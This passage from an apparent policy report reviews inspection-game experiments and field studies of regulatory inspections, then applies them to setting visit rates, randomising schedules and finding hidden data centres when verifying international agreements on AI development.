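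In each round, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one potential thief and could spend 5 points to check on them, earning 10 for catching a theft. A caught thief kept the 5 points but was fined 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. The prize *d* was therefore 5, and the penalty *b*, the fine minus the stolen points, was 1 or 20. The deterrence threshold is then 83% with the low fine and 20% with the high one.

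The model predicts that in equilibrium subjects will steal half the time, whatever the fine, because an inspection costs the inspector half of what catching a thief earns. Raising the fine should change only the inspection rate, which should fall from 83% to 20%. The observed figures below give the middle half of the rates across 15 rounds.

| Order of play | Thefts predicted | Thefts observed | Inspections predicted | Inspections observed |
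|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: low fine first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Group 1: then high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Group 2: high fine first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Group 2: then low fine | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Inspectors checked less often when the fine was high, as Tsebelis expected, but the drop was much smaller than the model predicts. Thefts also fell, which the model rules out, and the fine affected thefts more than inspections. The inspectors' reaction therefore weakened the fine's deterrent effect but did not cancel it.

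The same figures cast doubt on using the deterrence threshold to set a visit rate. With the high fine, inspectors typically checked at least 31% of the time, well above the threshold of 20%. At an inspection rate of 40%, a theft lost the thief 5 points on average (5 − 0.4 × 25), yet subjects still stole in a third to a half of all cases. With the low fine, inspectors never came near the threshold of 83%, so stealing gained points on average, yet subjects stayed honest 28% to 46% of the time. Their behaviour changed only gradually around the threshold.

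This may be partly because subjects had to learn the inspection rate from their own experience. After 15 rounds at a true rate of 35%, about one subject in six would have been inspected in 20% of rounds or fewer, and might reasonably have thought that stealing was profitable. Rauhut found that people learn slowly in this game. An inspectorate that publishes its visit rate would remove some of this uncertainty, but the Leipzig experiment did not test that kind of commitment.

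Misjudging the inspection rate does not seem to explain the results on its own, however. Rauhut and Junker simulated the experiment with two kinds of player. The first kind misjudged the chance of inspection but otherwise chose correctly, and no amount of misjudgement reproduced the results. The second kind also chose partly at random, and the simulation came close to the results when randomness had about as much weight in each decision as the payoffs. By that rule, a thief facing the high fine steals 50% of the time at the threshold, 38% of the time when the inspection rate is 40%, and stops completely only when inspection is certain. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of randomness they assumed, so these figures are better used as an illustration than as a forecast.

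*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a second experiment, with 200 subjects, that varied the inspectors' incentives instead. The model predicts that stronger incentives to inspect will reduce thefts without increasing inspections, because the thieves adjust first. Thefts did fall, but inspections rose. In both experiments, people responded to their own payoffs as well as their opponents', whereas players in a mixed equilibrium respond only to their opponents'. The fit may get worse as players are added. *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption* (Spengler, 2014) reports a pilot with a client, an official and an inspector. The equilibrium described only some of the average tendencies and did not describe how individual players behaved.

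### Penalties that somebody has to impose

The Leipzig fines were automatic, but in Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues' *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (2016), one player had to decide whether to punish the other. The 178 subjects at the University of Nottingham earned £13.21 on average. Each employer was paired with the same employee for at least 70 rounds. The employee chose to work or shirk, while the employer chose whether to inspect, at a cost of 15 points. An employee caught shirking lost a wage of 20 points.

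With these payoffs, the deterrence threshold is 75%, and employees also shirk 75% of the time in the single-round equilibrium. When employers had no further powers, they inspected in 70% of rounds overall, and the rate settled at the predicted 75% by the last third of the experiment. But employees shirked in only 46% of rounds.

At that rate of shirking, an inspection cost the employer 15 points and saved an average of about 9 in wages, so an employer thinking only of the current round should have stopped inspecting. Employers may have continued in order to influence later rounds, as the patient inspector in Andreozzi's model does.

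In the other versions of the experiment, employers could spend up to five points to respond to what the employee had done. The employee lost or gained three points for each point the employer spent.

| What the employer could do | Inspections | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 70% | 46% |
| Punish, but only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Reward, but only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
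| Punish with or without an inspection | 55% | 29% |
| Reward with or without an inspection | 32% | 15% |

In a single round, a selfish employer would never pay to punish anyone, which is the problem Iklé raised about treaties. But when employers could punish only after an inspection, they punished 62% of the shirkers they caught, usually as hard as they could. Each caught shirker lost an average of 6.3 points in addition to the wage. Adding this loss to the penalty lowers the threshold from 75% to 57%, close to the 56% of rounds in which employers inspected. The match may be luck, because when employers could also punish without inspecting, the same calculation gives a threshold of 41%, but they inspected 55% of the time.

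Receiving a punishment had no visible effect on what employees did next. In the version where punishment required an inspection first, employees shirked 48% of the time in the round after a maximum punishment and 50% of the time after being caught but not punished. Habitual shirkers may have received the heaviest punishments, which would hide some of the effect, but Nosenzo and colleagues conclude that punishment worked mainly as a threat.

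Rewards worked best when employers could give them without inspecting, which was possible because they knew from their own earnings whether the employee had worked. An inspectorate could not easily do the same and would usually have to visit first. When employers had to inspect before giving a reward, rewards did no better than punishments and needed more inspections.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), an earlier experiment, compared fines for violators with bonuses for people who complied. Theory predicts that fines will deter violations in this game, as in the Munich ticket model but not in Tsebelis's. It also predicts that bonuses will increase violations, because an inspector who has to pay them will inspect less. Fines deterred violations as predicted, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory implies.

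In a laboratory experiment by Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, subjects acting as judges saw an unreliable signal of whether someone had stolen. They punished less often when both the fine and the uncertainty were high, and they cared far more about punishing an innocent person than about letting a thief go. This reluctance undermines raising the fine as the easiest remedy for a low detection probability. If raising the penalty ratio from 4 to 9 halves the chance that anyone imposes the penalty, and violators who escape it keep the prize, the required detection probability stays at 20%.

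### What a visit does to the workplace that receives it

Field experiments have real inspectors and higher stakes. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous Californian industries that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

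The inspectors chose workplaces at random from a list, but the researchers did not have that list and had to build the comparison group themselves. Inspectors could also skip some of the workplaces on their list. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate in a review with the same title as the paper.

The same three researchers later obtained data on a national lottery that OSHA, the workplace safety agency whose fines Scholz studied, had used to choose which workplaces with especially high injury rates to inspect. The sample covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work. Serious injuries over four years differed by only 3% between workplaces the lottery selected and those it did not, and a difference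 that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect.

That figure understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces selected for inspection and also visited 24% of the others within three years. A rough correction for both gives about 5%. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports an estimate of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The 3% estimate deserves at least as much attention, because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance.

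These studies measure what happens after a visit. The workplaces in the comparison groups also knew that an inspector might come, so any injuries that this threat prevented would be missing from both groups. In the inspection game, however, a violator responds to the threat of a future visit, and a past visit matters only if it changes the chance of another visit or the penalty.

In a small Norwegian experiment, described in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle (2012) worked with the country's environmental agency to assign firms at random to different kinds of monitoring. The firms did not know they were in an experiment. Announcing more frequent audits had no effect on compliance, but an actual audit substantially improved a firm's later compliance. Inspectors on site also found more violations than firms reported when they audited themselves, so at least some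 of the self-reports were evasive.

Telle attributes the announcement's failure to the agency's habit of issuing warnings. If a first detection brings only a warning, its penalty is close to 0 and the deterrence threshold is close to 100%, so a modest rise in the audit rate should not change firms' behavior. After the warning, another detection could bring a real penalty, so a firm that calculated this way would ignore the announcement, wait for the first audit and then comply, as the Norwegian firms appeared to do. But managers also learn from an audit what is wrong and how to fix it, so the results fit Scholz's account of inattentive managers equally well.

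Other Norwegian data suggest that firms notice which violations are likely to be punished. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) reports that minor violations, which the agency rarely punished, were common, while serious ones, which faced credible punishment, were rarer. The comparison is not experimental, so serious violations might be rarer for other reasons, such as the danger to a firm's own staff.

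Telle reviews experiments in which tax authorities tested threats more directly. In Denmark, Kleven and colleagues arranged for taxpayers to receive letters announcing a 50% or 100% chance of an audit. Reported income rose, but by surprisingly little. One reason is that Danish employers and banks already report most income to the authorities, so the average taxpayer has little to hide. In an American experiment by Slemrod and colleagues, high-income taxpayers who received a letter announcing closer scrutiny reported much less tax than similar people who received no letter. They may have treated the tax return as an opening bid in a negotiation with the auditor. A frontier developer with a large legal department resembles these high-income taxpayers more than it does the average Danish taxpayer.

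### Why the Indian factories barely responded

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with an Indian environmental regulator that inspected factories less often than the law required. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and chose the additional visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, a disappointing result for advocates of random visits. Factories that would have been just above the legal limit moved to just below it, and overall pollution hardly changed.

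The factories could have polluted less. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary of the research, explains that most had installed the required equipment, which cut pollution sharply when they used it. The regulator sometimes closed factories, but it reserved such harsh penalties for the worst polluters, so an average factory would have escaped punishment even if an inspector had come every day.

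For an average factory, the chance that a penalty follows detection (*h* in the notation used for Iklé's objection) was close to 0. Microeconomic Insights compares the regulator to police who impound the cars of one in a hundred drivers they catch speeding. If *h* is 1/100 and an unpunished violator keeps the prize, even certain detection deters only a party whose penalty is at least 99 times its prize. The weak response is therefore consistent with the inspection game, though it contradicts the simpler belief that more visits mean more deterrence.

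Choosing factories at random made the visits less effective. The regulator already had some idea which factories were dirtiest and might visit them ten times a year, while half of all factories received less than one visit a year. The random visits therefore found many more small violations, but no more factories polluting at five or ten times the limit. Using a model they had fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

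In the inspection game, the inspector also makes more visits to the parties that gain most from a violation relative to the penalty, so this is not clear evidence against randomising. The regulator was roughly following the model's logic, with poor information.

The American visits had several advantages over the Indian ones. OSHA's lottery drew only from workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, so even the randomly chosen ones were dangerous. Fixing a hazard also saves an employer money, and the improvement often lasts after the inspector leaves. The Indian visits dealt with pollution equipment, which costs a factory money every day it runs and mostly benefits other people. An inspector who stays for about half an hour cannot tell whether the equipment runs for the rest of the year.

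Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where their statistical model predicted that a visit would prevent the most. Visiting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

### Visits that can be foreseen

For years, many American air monitors recorded pollution only once every six days, on dates that anyone could look up. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. The difference came from short-term reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

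The average gap was small, about 1.6% according to Law in Action's *When the Cat's Away the Mice Pollute*, but it was larger in areas with many mines or paper mills. Satellites also measure everything in the air, including dust and traffic fumes. If the plants that could shift their emissions produced a tenth of the total, they would have had to cut those emissions by about 16% on monitored days to create a 1.6% gap.

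A plant that uses a published monitoring calendar to pollute only on days when the monitor is off has a detection probability of 0. If the monitor ran on the same number of days, but at random, the probability would be one in six on every day. Random days would also improve the measurements, even if they deterred nobody, because a city could then lower its recorded average only by lowering its true one. Intermittent monitors still typically run every 3, 6 or 12 days on a predictable schedule, according to a report by the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general that Mitchell Williams' *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* summarises.

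In the Indian state of Rajasthan, Banerjee and colleagues ran an experiment that varied how predictable drunk-driving checkpoints were. Some police stations always set up their checkpoint on the same road, and others moved it among several roads. The moving checkpoints reduced accidents at night, while the fixed ones had no significant effect, even though they were at the location the police considered best. Drivers could learn where a fixed checkpoint was and take another road.

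In Chile, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomised visits to market traders who sold fish during a seasonal ban, and sent undercover shoppers to see who was still selling it. Visits on a predictable schedule worked less well than unpredictable ones. Very frequent visits also worked less well than less frequent ones, because they gave the traders more opportunities to learn how the inspectors operated and which loopholes would protect them. Extra visits can therefore achieve less when inspected parties learn from earlier ones how to avoid detection.

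An inspected party that operates the monitoring equipment doesn't need to predict inspections, because it can turn the equipment off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether American air monitors, which state and local agencies run, tended to be off when local governments were forecasting bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Innocent equipment failures should not become more common when bad air is forecast.

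Having outsiders run the monitors does not always solve the problem. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines Chinese cities whose monitoring stations are run by firms from elsewhere. Cities gave other contracts to the firms assigned to monitor them, and pollution readings dropped around the time the contracts were signed. City leaders who were still young enough for promotion drove the practice. An AI developer that chose and paid its own auditors could put them in a similar position.

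### What carries over to states and AI developers

The evidence on predictable inspections probably carries over best to states and AI developers. Drivers and fish traders had little at stake and no special training, and they still worked out how to avoid inspectors. A state with an intelligence service, or a developer with billions of dollars at stake, has more reason to avoid them and more means of doing so. How much a known schedule helps a violator depends on how long the violation takes. A 100-day training run cannot fit between monthly visits, but a two-week run can, and so can the deletion of incriminating logs.

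The Indian and Norwegian results should also hold for international inspections, perhaps more strongly. Both regulators could rely on national laws and courts, yet extra visits or announcements achieved little where penalties were unlikely. An international inspectorate whose findings go to a divided Security Council is in a weaker position than either regulator. AI developers resemble the factories more than states do, because a government can fine them and they cannot expel its inspectors. The field evidence is therefore a better guide to enforcing California's or the European Union's rules than to enforcing a treaty.

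The size of the effects is much less transferable. The 9% fall in injuries came from employers, most of whom did not want to injure anyone, so it is better evidence about accidents than about deliberate violations. A visit that made a developer read its agents' logs might prevent another incident like the Medicare breach, but the OSHA data give no reason to think the same visit would stop an executive who had already decided to hide a training run.

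Governments might follow the model more closely than the students in the experiments did, or less closely. A student who steals when the odds are unfavourable loses a few cents, while a government considering a secret programme may deliberate for months, so its choices should be less random. But the students knew the payoffs exactly and could learn from dozens of rounds, whereas a government decides on a breakout perhaps once and can only guess its chances of detection. The penalty ratios in Leipzig and Nottingham were 0.2, 0.33 and 4, which correspond to detection thresholds between 20% and 83%. No experiment has offered subjects a prize a hundred times as large as the penalty, for which the model predicts that only near-certain detection would deter them.

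An experiment on frontier developers themselves would take far too long. Suppose more frequent visits halved the yearly chance of a serious violation, from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 430 years of data from developers with frequent visits and the same from developers without them. With ten developers split evenly between the two groups, this would take about 86 years. A regulator could learn sooner by varying how often it visits and counting common failings, such as late or incomplete declarations, but a developer that files every form on time could still be hiding a training run.

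## How often to visit when the payoffs are unknown

An inspectorate has to set a visit rate long before it has evidence of what a violation is worth to the party it inspects, and it may never get that evidence. Governments can still choose a target detection probability, say 95%. The inspectorate can then calculate how many visits it needs from the number of sites, the chance that a visit reveals a violation, and the length of the response window, all of which it can count or test.

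The payoffs still matter when choosing the target. A detection probability of *P* deters a party whose prize is less than *P*/(1 − *P*) times its penalty, so a target of 95% deters a party whose prize is less than 19 times its penalty. Governments that choose 95% accept that inspections alone will not deter anyone with more to gain. But they can debate that choice openly, and none of the later steps requires an estimate of the prize.

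### How many sites and how many visits

Suppose developers have declared 40 data centres and inspectors visit 10 of them, chosen by lot. If one of the 40 is breaking the rules, they catch it 25% of the time. If two are, the chance of missing both is 30/40 × 29/39, or 56%, so inspectors catch at least one 44% of the time. In general, *n* visits to *N* sites, of which *k* are in violation, catch at least one with probability

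1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*).

A training run that needed five of the 40 sites at once would be caught 78% of the time with 10 visits and more than 95% of the time with 18. Catching a violation at a single site 95% of the time takes 38 visits. If a visit reveals a violation only 80% of the time, even visiting all 40 sites once catches a single violator only 80% of the time.

A single round of visits leaves out time. Suppose instead that visits to a site come at random, on average λ times a month, and that each has an independent chance *q* of revealing a violation in progress. The chance of detection within a response window of *w* months is then

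1 − e^(−λ*qw*).

This is Gan's formula with the rate of findings split into how often inspectors visit and how much they see. To reach 95%, λ*qw* has to be about 3, which means an average of three revealing visits per response window. The table gives the visits per site per year when *q* is 0.8.

| Detection target | Largest prize deterred, as a multiple of the penalty | Window of 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
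|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 24 |
| 95% | 19 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 15 | 45 |
| 99% | 99 | 5.8 | 12 | 23 | 69 |

Halving the window doubles the number of visits needed, while raising the target from 95% to 99% increases it by only about half. An error in the estimated window can therefore matter more than the choice between two high targets. The rates apply to each site, so with 40 sites and a target of 95%, the inspectorate needs 300 visits a year if the window is six months and 600 if it is three.

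Completely random visits can leave long gaps. At 7.5 visits a year, there is a 2% chance that no inspector comes for six months. A compromise is to divide the year into equal periods and make one visit on a random date in each. Comparing three ways to schedule six visits a year shows that the better plan depends on how long the violation takes. The comparison assumes that the violator starts the day after a visit and that a two-week violation leaves no trace afterwards.

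| Plan | Chance of catching a six-month violation in time | Chance of catching a two-week violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date every two months | At least 96% | 0% |
| Random date in each two-month period | At least 96% | 0% to 20%, depending on the date of the last visit |
| Wholly random dates | 91% | 18% |

For a training run that occupies a data centre for months, the compromise is the best of the three because it guarantees at least two visits in any six months and is harder to prepare for than fixed dates. For a short run, completely random dates are safer because the operator cannot use a recent visit to predict the next one.

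### Choosing the date of a single visit

An inspectorate with very few visits can plan for the worst possible timing, using mathematics from machine maintenance. Roeloffs (1963) describes a schedule that Derman had devised for a machine whose failures nobody notices until someone checks it. Derman assumed no knowledge of when failures tend to happen and minimised the largest expected cost. *Imperfect Inspection Games* explains that Diamond then replaced the machine with an operator who chooses when to break the rule. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, Diamond (1982) gave the inspector a fixed number of visits that the operator cannot observe, and looked for random dates that minimise the expected delay before detection.

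Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, considers a plant where inspectors take a full inventory at the end of each year and can make one surprise visit in between. If the visit always comes at the end of June, a violation that begins on 1 January or just after the visit goes undetected for six months. Choosing the date at random, with every date equally likely, is no better, because a violation that begins on 1 January still goes undetected for six months on average.

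The best plan makes the visit more likely as the year goes on and rules it out after mid-August. If *t* is the fraction of the year that has passed, the probability that the visit has already happened is −ln(1 − *t*), which reaches 1 when *t* is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The expected delay before detection is 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months, for any violation that begins before mid-August. A violator gains nothing by starting later, since the December inventory will find the violation in less than 4.4 months.

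An inspectorate that can come only at the end of a quarter should choose March with probability 1/3, June with probability 1/2 and September with probability 1/6. This gives an expected delay of 5.5 months. In Krieger's figures, having 12 possible dates cuts the delay to about 4.7 months, so inspectors gain little more from being able to come on any day.

However, an operator usually notices when inspectors arrive. If it waits for the visit and starts its violation the next day, the plan above gives it an average of 7.6 months before the inventory. Against such an operator, no choice of date does better than six months. Diamond's assumption fits some other checks better, such as satellite images or samples that auditors draw from stored logs without telling the developer which ones. It also fits a violation that the operator has to start at the beginning of the year.

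Minimising the average delay may also be the wrong aim. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies games with a "critical time" within which inspectors must find a violation, much like the response window. Suppose the critical time is three months and the single visit again comes at the end of March, June or September. An even lottery gives at least a 1/3 chance of catching any violation in time, and no plan can guarantee more. Under the plan that minimises the average delay, a violation beginning on 1 July has only a 1/6 chance of being caught in time. When a late finding is worthless, the inspectorate should therefore use the even lottery, which is also von Stengel's plan when the penalty is negligible.

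### The weakest check

All these calculations concern sites that inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks: confirming that developers produced their declared models as claimed, confirming that those models have the required properties, accounting for all the computing in known data centres, and making sure that nobody has hidden ones. The paper points out that a violator who wants to avoid being caught will take the route with the lowest detection probability, which becomes the detection probability of the whole regime.

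If inspectors would catch violations of the four kinds 95%, 90%, 85% and 20% of the time, the regime's detection probability is 20%. Raising the 20% to 40% would double that probability, but raising the 95% to 99% would not change it. Using several methods to detect the same kind of violation does increase the chance of catching it, provided the methods fail independently. For example, three methods that would each find a hidden data centre 40% of the time would together find it 78% of the time.

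The paper adds that this rule does not account for small violations on several routes at once. A developer might combine unreported computing at its declared sites with a hidden cluster too small to attract attention. The rule also treats every route as equally valuable to the violator. If a hidden cluster would be too slow to matter, as Kokotajlo argues, a low chance of finding it is less serious. Inspectors should therefore consider what each route could produce within the response window.

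### Finding undeclared sites

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how the chance of finding a hidden data centre depends on its size. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. The last column assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer outside could see | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
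|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide it. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A cluster at the lower end of that range could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations in a month, which is shorter than the time between visits in most schedules.

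Several smaller sites could also train one model together. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider clusters of 5,000 chips each. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, probably too little to reveal it, and about 500 existing data centres are large enough to house one. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of buildings.

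Chip records are already fairly good. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and could probably trace much of the rest. That might leave about a million unaccounted for, which is only a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

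The best time to look for a hidden site may be while it is being built. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a working data centre on the seabed could perhaps go completely undetected. Satellites would be much more likely to detect its construction or maintenance if governments used them to watch shipyards and cable-laying vessels. Underground sites are easier to maintain and may be easier to find once built, but a builder can disguise the digging as mining.

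Syria shows how much can remain undeclared under a treaty with regular inspections. Inspectors spent years checking what its government had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After that government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors much wider access. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (2026), reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, and that its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025.

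### Visits that reveal less

The inspected party also influences *q*, the chance that a visit reveals a violation. *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994) models a firm that can spend money on preventing pollution or on making its plant harder to inspect. The firm might build clean sections only to be inspected, or buy the surrounding land to keep remote sensors at a distance.

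More frequent inspections make concealment more valuable to the firm. In Heyes's model, this can outweigh the added deterrence, so that the firm takes less care. In the borderline case, where each extra dollar spent on concealment cuts the chance of a successful visit by the same percentage, the firm responds to more frequent visits entirely with concealment and takes no more care. Higher fines have the same effect as more frequent visits. More thorough inspections always help in the model, because they make concealment less effective and so less worth spending money on.

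Under the timing formula, more visits can lower the chance of detection if the developer responds by reducing *q*. An inspectorate that makes 7.5 visits a year with *q* at 0.8 has a 95% chance of detecting a violation within six months. If it makes 15 visits a year and the developer cuts *q* to 0.3, the chance falls to 89%. A developer can also weaken sampling. If it adds 40 harmless sites to the original 40, it halves the chance that 10 visits will find the one that matters.

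Heyes's result is theoretical, and whether frequent visits backfire depends on how easy it is to conceal violations. Chilean fish traders learned from frequent visits how to evade inspectors, which suggests that the problem is real. Heyes also warns that more frequent visits may work well at first and then lose their effect, because concealment takes time to develop. An inspectorate could watch for this by arranging with a few developers to plant mock violations without telling its inspectors. The share the inspectors find is an estimate of *q*, although real violators might hide their violations better.

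Inspectors can only make thorough visits if they understand the work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A smaller staff of better-paid specialists might therefore detect more than a large staff that can do little beyond counting chips.

### How many visits a state will accept

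Visits can reveal a state's weaknesses as well as its violations. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that could arm in secret and a rival that wants to monitor it. The monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much about the state's weaknesses that the rival would do better to attack or build up its own arms. The first condition sets a minimum level of monitoring and the second sets a maximum, so no agreement is possible if the minimum is above the maximum. If inspections revealed only violations, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

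Coe and Vaynman list the frequency of inspections among the things states can adjust. In 1951 the CIA concluded that more frequent and thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but increase the risk of exposing American secrets. Inspectors in a data centre would pose a similar problem. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that they could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which facilities do national security work.

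Suppose a state will accept at most six random visits a year to each site. With *q* at 0.8, the chance of detection is 91% within six months, 70% within three months and 45% within six weeks. So if the window shrinks as in Gan's model, an agreement can end up with too few visits even if the state never refuses an inspector. Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected side can check what information leaves the building. This might raise the number of visits a state will tolerate, but Daley thinks the approach is unproven against a determined government.

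The target itself is also open to negotiation. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Analysts could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake using seismographs, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley stresses that both numbers were judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a technical calculation.

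A calculation could still have shown how much the difference mattered. Suppose that 50 tremors a year remained suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 50% and 81%. Anyone worried about a single test would have found both offers far too low, while someone worried about a series of tests might have accepted either. Inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first, so the real chances would probably have been higher.

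According to a 1963 American government paper cited in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the Soviet Union's main concern was military, since access to its territory might help the United States choose targets. The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

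### What existing inspectorates manage

The IAEA reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about 2.3 per location. If it spread these visits evenly across locations and at random times, with *q* at 0.8, it would have an 84% chance of detecting a violation within a year but only a 14% chance within a month.

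In practice the IAEA visits some places far more often than others. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) restates its goal of detecting within one month any diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The goal is one year for low-enriched uranium, which a state would first have to enrich further. So the agency already ties how often it checks to a response window, without estimating what a bomb is worth to each state. Regular monthly visits with *q* at 0.8 would meet the one-month goal 80% of the time, and reaching 95% with random visits alone would take 45 a year. The IAEA also relies on cameras and seals that keep working between visits.

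The OPCW's budget sets how many inspections it carries out. In the budget decision of the OPCW (2025), members approved 210 inspections of the civilian chemical industry for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation welcomed a budget with almost no growth but pressed for 241 inspections, the usual number before the pandemic. The convention covers several thousand civilian plants. If there were 5,000 and inspectors chose evenly among them, 241 visits would give each plant about a 5% chance of an inspection in a year. In practice, the OPCW visits plants more often if they handle the most dangerous chemicals.

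An AI inspectorate with 40 sites and a six-month window would need 300 visits a year, more than the OPCW makes to the entire chemical industry. This may be feasible. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to NEI Magazine, or nearly five days per activity. At that rate, 300 visits would take about 1,400 days. But if the agreement covered all of the roughly 500 data centres above 10 MW, the same target would require 3,750 visits a year, more than the IAEA makes worldwide.

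If the window is shorter still, inspectors may have to stay on site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. For an AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of computing as the main check, with visits as a backup.

### Rules an inspectorate can use

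Inspectors should choose their dates and sites at random. This rule has the best evidence behind it, since drivers, traders and polluters all exploited inspections they could predict. For long violations, one random date in each period is enough, but the dates should be completely random if a violation could begin and end between two visits.

An inspectorate should also keep visits in reserve, so that no party can tell when it is safe from inspection. Von Stengel's proof supports this rule, as does the example of the operator who gains months by waiting until the year's only visit has passed. The Chemical Weapons Convention breaks the rule by allowing no more than two routine inspections of a civilian plant in a calendar year. After the second, the plant can face only a challenge inspection until January. Random visits need a flexible budget. If the average is 300 a year, the total will exceed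 about 335 in one year out of 40, and running out of money in November would have the same effect as a quota.

An inspectorate should set its visit rate by the response window. For a 95% chance of detecting a violation within the window, it needs about three visits per window that would each reveal the violation. The arithmetic is sound, but estimates of the window are rough, so the inspectorate should recalculate the rate whenever new chips or algorithms change how quickly a violator could finish. An agreement should let it do so without renegotiation.

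An inspectorate should strengthen its weakest check before adding visits. Suppose it would detect 95% of violations at its 40 declared sites within six months, but only 20% of hidden clusters that could do the same damage. It could cut its visits from 7.5 to 4 per site, which would lower detection at declared sites to 80%, and use the money saved on 140 visits to track chips and search for hidden sites. Even before this work improved detection of hidden clusters, the regime would be no weaker, because a careful violator would already have chosen to hide.
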